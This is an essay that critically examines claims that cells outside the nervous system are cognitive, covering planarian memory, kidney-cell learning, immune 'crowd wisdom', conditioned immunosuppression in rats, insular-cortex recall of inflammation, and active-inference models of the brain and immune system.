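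Levin's best-known evidence comes from planarians, flatworms that can regrow a lost head. In 2013 he and Tal Shomrat kept some worms in rough-floored dishes and others in smooth ones, with liver as food. They cut off the worms' heads and waited two weeks for new ones to grow. According to Scientific American, the regenerated worms from the rough dishes then learned to go for liver on a rough floor faster than the others. This was relearning, since the worms needed a reminder before their advantage showed.

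This remarkable result doesn't show that memory exists outside nerve cells. Planarians have nerve cords along the length of the body, so a headless worm still has plenty of neurons. Scientific American then credits Levin with showing that ordinary cells store information through small changes in electric fields. The Levin Lab is more cautious, and says "We don't know yet" about where the planarian's memory is stored.

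Insects that rebuild their brains during metamorphosis raise the same problem. In 2008, Douglas Blackiston, Elena Silva Casey and Martha Weiss trained tobacco hornworm caterpillars to avoid an odour by pairing it with electric shocks. Caterpillars trained in the last larval stage still avoided the odour as moths, but those trained two stages earlier did not. The team attributed the lasting memory to brain regions that develop late in the caterpillar and survive metamorphosis, so the memory probably stayed in neurons.

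Evidence from human body cells is rarer and more relevant. In the podcast interview *Nikolay Kukushkin discusses his book, 'One Hand Clapping'* (Middlebrooks, 2025), the neuroscientist says that kidney cells form memories "in the same exact way as neurons do". He and his colleagues gave cultured kidney cells pulses of chemicals that imitate the signals neurons receive during learning. Several short, spaced pulses switched on a test gene more strongly, and for longer, than one continuous pulse. Similarly, students remember more from spaced study than from cramming. The cells came from a laboratory line, HEK293, that makes many proteins typical of neurons, so ordinary kidney cells may behave differently. Still, the experiment shows that at least part of the chemistry of memory works outside the nervous system.

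Comparisons of genes also support the argument. In 2003 Katsuhiko Mineta and colleagues examined 116 planarian genes related to the nervous system. More than 95% had counterparts in fruit flies, nematode worms and humans. About 30% had counterparts in yeast and the plant *Arabidopsis*, which have no neurons. Those genes must be older than nervous systems, and presumably took on a new role as nervous systems evolved. This is evidence that organisms with and without neurons share some parts, but it doesn't establish that those parts have a cognitive function in yeast.

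Rorot (2026), in *Looking for keys in model organisms*, describes how research in this field moves from simple organisms to brains. It often begins with a sketch, an incomplete mapping based on rules of thumb that later work fills in or corrects. In what Rorot calls an "interpretation-sketch", researchers redescribe their findings about an organism in the terms of another field. Supporters of "plant neurobiology", for example, saw a structural likeness between the way root cells move the hormone auxin and the way neurons move neurotransmitters, and inferred a similar function. They called the ends of the root cells "plant synapses", and met a good deal of scepticism. Such a sketch can usefully guide experiments, as long as researchers don't mistake it for a complete mapping.

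### Is the conclusion true by definition?

The five-step argument does not depend on these experiments. Even if all of them had failed, with no habituation in slime moulds and no imprint in biofilms, cells would still process information and organize themselves, so they would still be cognitive on the minimal definition. The experiments support a different and more interesting claim, that some cells without a nervous system have particular abilities, such as habituation, that people used to attribute only to animals with one. That claim is worth testing because it could have turned out false, but nobody has shown that all cells have such abilities.

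The minimal definition rules out the pocket calculator, but *The brain is not mental!* never says precisely what counts as processing information, and it accepts that physical systems can organize themselves too. Without a stricter account, it is unclear why Pearson's simulated chemical spots, which grow, divide and respond to the chemicals around them, should not count as cognitive.

Levin's defence is that definitions should be judged by their usefulness. In the Levin Lab's answers, a system's level of cognition is the highest level that is useful for an observer to attribute to it when predicting, controlling or communicating with it. He writes that even a bowling ball has a tiny goal, because the engineer of a roller coaster has to get the cars up the hill but can leave them to come down on their own. This approach makes "cells are cognitive" a claim that experiments can test, which is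 an improvement on a stipulation, but it also makes cognition depend partly on the observer. *The brain is not mental!* instead claims that cognitive processing takes place in every cell, regardless of who is observing.

Levin has also answered the charge that applying mental terms to cells is a category error, a confusion about what kind of thing one is describing. He points out that a few hundred years ago, people would have thought it a category error to apply the same laws to falling objects and planets, and he argues that categories should change with the science. He is right that definitions cannot settle the issue. But Newton's unification was accepted because one set of equations predicted the paths of both cannonballs and moons, and basal cognition has no comparable law yet.

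He also argues from continuity. Each of us was once a single egg cell, and cognition doesn't suddenly appear at any moment in development, so he thinks the only defensible view is that cognition is a matter of degree. That may well be true, but it doesn't follow that the egg has any cognition. There is also no exact moment at which a child becomes able to speak French, but a fertilized egg doesn't have that ability to any degree.

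More recently, Chis Ciure and Levin (2025), in *Cognition all the way down 2.0*, have proposed a measurable mark of cognition, which is how efficiently a living system searches for a solution. If blind wandering would take 1,000 steps to reach food and an amoeba takes 10, the amoeba is a hundred times more efficient. This proposal is better than the minimal definition because it allows for degrees and a cell could score badly. It still needs a condition to exclude a bowling ball, which also reaches the bottom of a hill much faster than it would by wandering at random. Elsewhere Levin supplies one when he stresses that developing tissues find new ways to reach the same result after a disturbance, which a ball stopped by a wall does not do.

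### Where Levin and Ciaunica put the weight

In January 2025 the two discussed these ideas on the Theories of Everything podcast, in *Breakthrough Biology Research* (2025). Topics include goal-seeking in biology, "adult-centric" views of the mind and the sharing of a self in pregnancy. According to Theories of Everything, both hold that the self emerges from the collective behaviour of cells and that goal-directed systems extend far beyond the brain.

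In their published work, Levin is most interested in what cells can achieve in any arrangement, while Ciaunica is more interested in how a particular human being came to be. Some of Levin's favourite examples are xenobots and Anthrobots, small moving structures that form outside the body from frog cells and human airway cells respectively. They interest him because evolution never selected for them in that form. Ciaunica thinks cognitive scientists go wrong when they start with an adult brain and forget that every brain first grew inside another person's body. The two views are compatible but need different evidence. Anthrobots bear directly on Levin's claim about cells but hardly at all on Ciaunica's claim about the history of the self.

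### Do we think with all our cells?

Even if every cell is cognitive, it doesn't follow that a person thinks with every cell. Every member of a jury digests lunch, but digestion plays no part in how the jury reaches its verdict. Levin said in an interview on tim.blog (2026) that you know things your individual neurons do not. If a whole can know things its parts do not, the parts can also process information that plays no role in the whole's thinking.

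The paper's argument from cells to thought relies on the fact that other cells affect neurons, including through signals between the immune and nervous systems. But something can influence thinking without being part of it. The heart and thinking affect each other, since a person whose heart stops loses consciousness within seconds, and a hard sum can make the heart beat faster. Yet few people would conclude that the heart does some of the arithmetic. The philosophers Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa call this inference the coupling-constitution fallacy. They were criticizing philosophers who count notebooks as part of the mind, but the point applies equally to organs such as the liver and lymph nodes.

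Ciaunica and her co-authors would probably say that the objection assumes what they deny, that the brain thinks and the rest of the body only keeps it alive. They argue that the brain is part of the body and that dividing the two is unwarranted unless one is a dualist. This argument fails because the kidneys are part of the body too, and one can hold that they filter the blood and the lungs do not without being a dualist.

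They answer this better when they discuss what single cells can detect. An individual immune cell responds only to what its own receptors pick up, so a response that suits the whole body has to come from many cells together. Neurons are limited in the same way. Ciaunica and her co-authors speculate that decisions may likewise emerge from the interaction of whole neural, immune and hormonal networks. On this view, a cell takes part in thinking because it contributes to the joint result, not merely because it processes information.

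That would include some cells that are not neurons. There is a good case for astrocytes, brain cells that help synapses form and regulate the neurotransmitters around them. The case is weak for a liver cell that maintains the blood sugar of someone doing a crossword. To make the case for any cell, an experimenter would have to change the signal it sends and find a matching change in what the person perceives, remembers or decides. Slower or foggier thinking would not be enough, because a weak heart can cause that too.

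## How immune and nerve cells process information together

Immune cells come closer to meeting this standard than liver cells do. Someone with flu may lose interest in food and company, largely because of signals from immune cells. In *The brain is not mental!*, Ciaunica and her co-authors use the immune system as their main example, citing both its influence on the brain and what immune cells can do among themselves.

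### What immune cells can do

The immune system distinguishes self from non-self, but it also has to find the body's own cells that are cancerous, damaged or in the wrong place, and leave harmless foreign matter alone. Because it has a memory, a second exposure to a microbe usually brings a faster and stronger response than the first, which is why vaccines work.

Some immune cells also go through a kind of training. As they mature, those that can recognize foreign molecules without attacking the body's own tissues survive, and the rest self-destruct. This is more like natural selection than learning, because the population improves through the death of unsuitable cells while no single cell improves. Natural killer cells, which destroy infected and cancerous cells, come closer to learning, because while each one is immature, the body adjusts how readily it responds.

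Each immune cell detects very little, so the immunologists Irun Cohen and Sol Efroni proposed in 2019 that immune cells reach decisions together through "crowd wisdom". Crowd wisdom is usually explained statistically. If, hypothetically, 101 cells each judged correctly 60% of the time whether a tissue was infected, and their errors were independent, the majority would be right about 98% of the time. But immune cells act together by constantly signalling to one another, so their errors are not independent. A false alarm in a few cells can spread to many, which reduces the accuracy gained by combining their judgments.

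In 1979, the biologist Francisco Varela argued that the immune system is cognitive because it is sensitive to a certain range of events, adapts flexibly and has a self-contained organization, which he called closure (Gough 2024, *Between Mind and Body?*). In 1991, he and the immunologist António Coutinho coined the word "immunoknowledge" in work on the interplay between the immune system and the rest of the body. Ciaunica and her co-authors take up the idea that the immune system has knowledge and add evidence of how immune and nerve cells affect each other.

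### Signals in both directions

Under stress, the hypothalamus at the base of the brain releases a hormone that makes the pituitary gland release another, which makes the adrenal glands release cortisol. Cortisol suppresses macrophages, which engulf microbes, and Th1 cells, which are helper T cells that activate macrophages. The brain also acts on immune cells more directly through sympathetic nerves, which prepare the body for action. These nerves run into the lymph nodes and bone marrow, and immune cells have receptors for the transmitters the nerves release. Although stress can weaken immunity, short-term stress also sends some immune cells through the blood to the skin, where they are well placed to meet microbes that enter through a scratch or bite.

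Immune cells send signals back by releasing cytokines, signalling proteins such as interleukin-1 (IL-1), IL-6 and tumour necrosis factor (TNF). These make the hypothalamus start the sequence that ends in the release of cortisol, which then reduces the inflammation. If an infection persists, cytokines can also cause sickness behaviour, a mixture of poor appetite, low mood, social withdrawal and muddled thinking. Gough cites experiments in which researchers induced inflammation outside the brain. Rats developed something like depression, and human volunteers became less able to feel pleasure and less interested in company. Because the researchers induced the inflammation themselves, these results are evidence that it caused the changes.

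The brain also has its own immune cells, called microglia. They come from the embryo's yolk sac, are among the first cells to settle in the brain, and help shape it, for instance by removing surplus synapses. Unfortunately, *The brain is not mental!* discusses them only briefly. Microglia are probably the best immune candidates for a part in human thought, because they live among the neurons and alter their connections. Even so, they could help build a circuit without taking part in what it later does.

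### Learned suppression of immunity

In the 1970s the psychologist Robert Ader was teaching rats to avoid saccharin by pairing it with cyclophosphamide, a drug that upsets the stomach. According to Gough, the rats began to die of infections when they had to keep drinking saccharin, and those that got more of it died at a higher rate. Cyclophosphamide also suppresses the immune system, so Ader suspected that the taste alone now suppressed it too.

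Ader and the immunologist Nicholas Cohen tested this in *Behaviorally conditioned immunosuppression* (1975). They gave rats saccharin with the drug, waited three days and injected sheep red blood cells, which a rat's immune system treats as foreign. Six days later, they measured the rats' antibodies against the sheep cells.

| Group | Antibodies against sheep cells |
|---|---|
| Placebo instead of the drug | High |
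| Not conditioned (drug not paired with saccharin) | High |
| Conditioned, no more saccharin | High |
| Conditioned, saccharin again with the sheep cells or later | Significantly reduced |
| Conditioned, drug again with the sheep cells | None detected |

All the conditioned rats had received the drug during training, so any lingering effect should have been the same in each of them. Yet antibodies stayed high in those that never tasted saccharin again. Ader and Cohen also trained rats with lithium chloride, which makes them ill without suppressing immunity. These rats also learned to avoid saccharin, but tasting it did not lower their antibodies, so nausea or dislike of the taste cannot be the whole explanation.

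*The efferent pathway hypothesis* describes an earlier finding from about 1926, when Metalnikov and Chorine reported that scratching or warming the skin could change animals' immune responses after repeated pairing with an immune stimulus. Many laboratories have since reproduced Ader and Cohen's effect, as *Differential gene expression during recall of behaviorally conditioned immune enhancement in rats* notes, though not every attempt has succeeded. *Catechol-O-Methyltransferase Val158Met Polymorphism Is Associated with Somatosensory Amplification and Nocebo Responses* describes a human version, in which volunteers take the immunosuppressant ciclosporin with green strawberry milk flavoured with lavender oil. When they later have the drink without the drug, their T cells multiply less and make less of certain cytokines.

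Such effects may be too weak to treat a disease. In *Sustained learned immunosuppression could not prevent local allergic ear swelling in a rat model of contact hypersensitivity*, researchers gave conditioned rats saccharin with a quarter of the full dose of ciclosporin. This lowered their levels of IL-2, a cytokine that makes T cells multiply, but only the full dose reduced the allergic ear swelling.

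Ader and Cohen's rats probably learned what saccharin meant in the brain rather than in the immune system, just as Pavlov's dogs did not learn in their salivary glands. *Remembering immunity* (Koren, Krot and colleagues, 2020) cites lesion studies in which immune conditioning depended on the insular cortex, a region that monitors the body's internal state.

### Reviving an old inflammation

Koren and colleagues then tested whether the insular cortex stores information about past inflammation. They gave mice a chemical that causes colitis, an inflammation of the colon. Two days later, they genetically installed a switch in the insular neurons that were active at the time. After letting the mice recover for four weeks, they gave them a drug that turned the switch on. About 49% of the neurons showed a marker of activity, compared with 6% in mice without the switch.

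The colon became inflamed again, although nothing had irritated it. White blood cells gathered in its lining, and levels of TNF and IL-6 rose. Immune cells in the blood and nearby lymph nodes did not change significantly. Reactivating neurons that the team had labelled before the colitis or during recovery did not have this effect, and neither did activating about twice as many insular neurons regardless of their earlier activity.

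To see whether the effect was specific to the colon, the team also injected zymosan to cause peritonitis, an inflammation of the abdominal cavity. When they reactivated the neurons that had been active during the peritonitis, white blood cells in the abdomen carried more of a receptor that recognizes zymosan. So the brain can start more than one kind of inflammation, depending on which neurons are active.

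But the revived colitis differed somewhat from the original. For example, reactivating the neurons raised the overall share of white blood cells in the colon, which the original colitis had not done. The neurons may have registered pain or discomfort in the gut rather than the immune response itself. The peritonitis result makes that less likely but doesn't rule it out.

Kayyal, Cruciani and colleagues connect this work with Ader and Cohen's in *Retrieval of conditioned immune response in male mice is mediated by an anterior–posterior insula circuit*. They found that a learned immune response depends on a circuit between the front of the insula, which represents taste, and the back, which represents immune responses. This is roughly what one would expect if a taste brings back a record of an earlier immune state.

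### A brainstem control on inflammation

Jin, Li and colleagues (2024), in *A body–brain circuit that regulates body inflammatory responses*, studied ongoing inflammation by injecting mice with LPS, a component of bacterial membranes. The injection activated neurons in the caudal nucleus of the solitary tract. This part of the brainstem receives signals from the vagus nerve, which links the brain with many internal organs. Cutting the nerve's branches below the diaphragm removed about 80% of the response, so most of the information had travelled along the nerve.

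When the team silenced these neurons, the same injection of LPS caused much more inflammation. IL-1β, a form of IL-1, rose from about 200 to 800 picograms per millilitre of blood, while the anti-inflammatory IL-10 fell from 750 to about 250. When the team stimulated the neurons instead, cytokines that promote inflammation fell by nearly 70% and IL-10 rose almost tenfold. Each group had only six mice, but the changes were large and went in opposite directions, as they should if the neurons restrain inflammation.

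Jin and colleagues also recorded from 423 sensory neurons of the vagus nerve. Twenty-one responded to TNF or IL-1β, and eleven others responded to IL-10. *Neural representation of cytokines by vagal sensory neurons* describes a more mixed arrangement, in which some neurons respond to one cytokine and others to several, and each cytokine produces a different pattern of activity. In either case, the brain receives information about which cytokines are present.

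Stimulating the brainstem neurons in healthy mice did not change their cytokine levels, so this circuit adjusts inflammation that is already under way, but the insular neurons could start it. The more recent *Central neurons encode interleukin-1β signals and mediate stress-induced inflammation* reports that neurons in the bed nucleus of the stria terminalis, a region involved in stress, could also start inflammation. When researchers reactivated neurons there that had responded to IL-1β, without giving a new dose, IL-6 in the blood rose tenfold, body temperature fell and the heart sped up.

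Nobody has done comparable experiments on human brains, but imaging gives some indirect support. *Cortical circuits linking peripheral inflammation to affective states* reports that in patients with arthritis, TNF-blocking drugs change activity in the insula before they reduce joint inflammation.

### One blanket around brain and immune system

Bhat and colleagues use active inference to explain why the immune and nervous systems are closely linked. They begin with a Markov blanket for the immune system alone. Its sensory states register mannose (a sugar on the surface of many microbes), specific antigens (the molecules that antibodies recognize) and the protein fragments that infected cells display on MHC-I.

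The active states of the immune system's Markov blanket are three means of attack. CD8+ T cells release perforin and other molecules that kill infected cells, a cluster of blood proteins called the membrane attack complex punches holes in microbes, and macrophages and neutrophils engulf them. The external states are the microbe's identity and its numbers inside and outside the body's cells. The internal states are the concentrations of immune cells, which encode estimates of those numbers. The assignment is a little loose, since macrophages are an active state when they engulf microbes but their concentration is also an internal state.

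Bhat and colleagues then draw a larger blanket around the brain and immune system. The two are physically connected, mainly through the hypothalamus, so they can be described as improving a single generative model. In this model, interferon gamma from Th1 cells signals the predicted amount of a microbe, and the activity of complement, a set of blood proteins that react to microbes, signals the actual amount. Macrophages release the cytokine IL-12 according to the difference, which is the prediction error. The body can reduce this error by killing microbes or by strengthening the Th1 response until the prediction matches the actual amount.

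Cortisol signals the expected variance, meaning how far the detected amount is likely to be from the prediction. High variance means low precision, so when cortisol is high, an error has less effect and the Th1 response grows less. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the system's prior estimate is 10 units of a microbe, with a variance of 100, and it detects 50. If the signal's variance is also 100, Bayes' rule for normal distributions moves the estimate to 30. If the signal's variance is 900, the estimate moves only to 14.

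The scheme also applies to Ader and Cohen's experiment with rats. Cyclophosphamide stops the immune system from responding to antigens, which is like treating them as unreliable evidence of infection. If this happens only in the presence of saccharin, the rat learns to give antigens low precision whenever it tastes saccharin.

This is an ingenious account, but Bhat and colleagues propose models without running any simulations. Physicians were already using drugs related to cortisol to reduce inflammation, so that effect is not new evidence for the model. The claim that cortisol tracks variance could be tested separately. If it is correct, animals whose exposure to a bacterial molecule varies unpredictably should produce more cortisol than animals with steady exposure to the same average amount.

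The shared Markov blanket adds little to the case for immune cognition. Bhat and colleagues justify it by the connections between the immune and nervous systems, but the brain and the stomach are also connected, so the same reasoning would allow a blanket around those two.

### Cognitive system or influence on one?

Everyone in this debate accepts that the brain and immune system affect each other. On the more conservative view, the brain does the thinking, the immune system defends the body, and each alters how the other works. Greslehner, Boem and colleagues (2023), in *Philosophical perspectives on neuroendocrine-immune interactions*, call this the building-block model because it gives each system one main function and adds the systems together. They criticize both this model and the idea that the brain is a "governor" controlling immunity, since the systems develop, evolve and work together.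 They are right that the division is crude, but it doesn't follow that the immune system is cognitive too.

Gough, a philosopher, argues that the immune system is both cognitive and psychological. Gough defines the cognitive as whatever the best possible cognitive science would study, and the psychological as whatever the best possible psychology would study. Gough avoids relying on a definition like the minimal one in *The brain is not mental!* because it would persuade only those who already accept it. Gough gives three reasons for both sciences to study the immune system in its own right. Some researchers in both fields already do, models of learning and computation apply to it, and it bears on things these researchers want to explain, such as personality, trauma and psychiatric illness.

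Gough anticipates the objection that the immune system is merely coupled to cognition, just as culture is not psychological even though social psychologists have to discuss it. Gough replies that the immune system also resembles cognitive systems. For instance, it responds differently to different social events, and psychotherapy can improve how it works.

These examples are less convincing than they look. If the brain recognizes a social threat and changes immune activity through nerves and cortisol, then the brain has made the fine distinction. Sweat glands similarly respond to a job interview because the brain signals them. Immune memory is better evidence, because immune cells hold it themselves. After vaccination, a person's immune cells carry detailed information about a virus, and as far as anyone knows, the brain does not have that information.

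A plausible position between these two is the physiologist Edwin Blalock's proposal that the immune system is a sense, which detects microbes much as the eyes detect light. The recordings from the vagus nerve fit this well. Few people would say that eyes think, but eyes do more than modulate the brain, because they supply information that it could not get otherwise.

Even if Gough is right, the argument supports only part of what Ciaunica and her co-authors want to show. Gough's reasons concern particular features of the immune system, so muscle or kidney cells would need a separate argument. Gough also suggests that directing how immune cells specialize during a viral infection may be cognitive without being psychological, and would rather drop the word "mind" from the definition of both sciences than stretch it to cover such processes. This is a much weaker claim than saying that we think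 with those cells.
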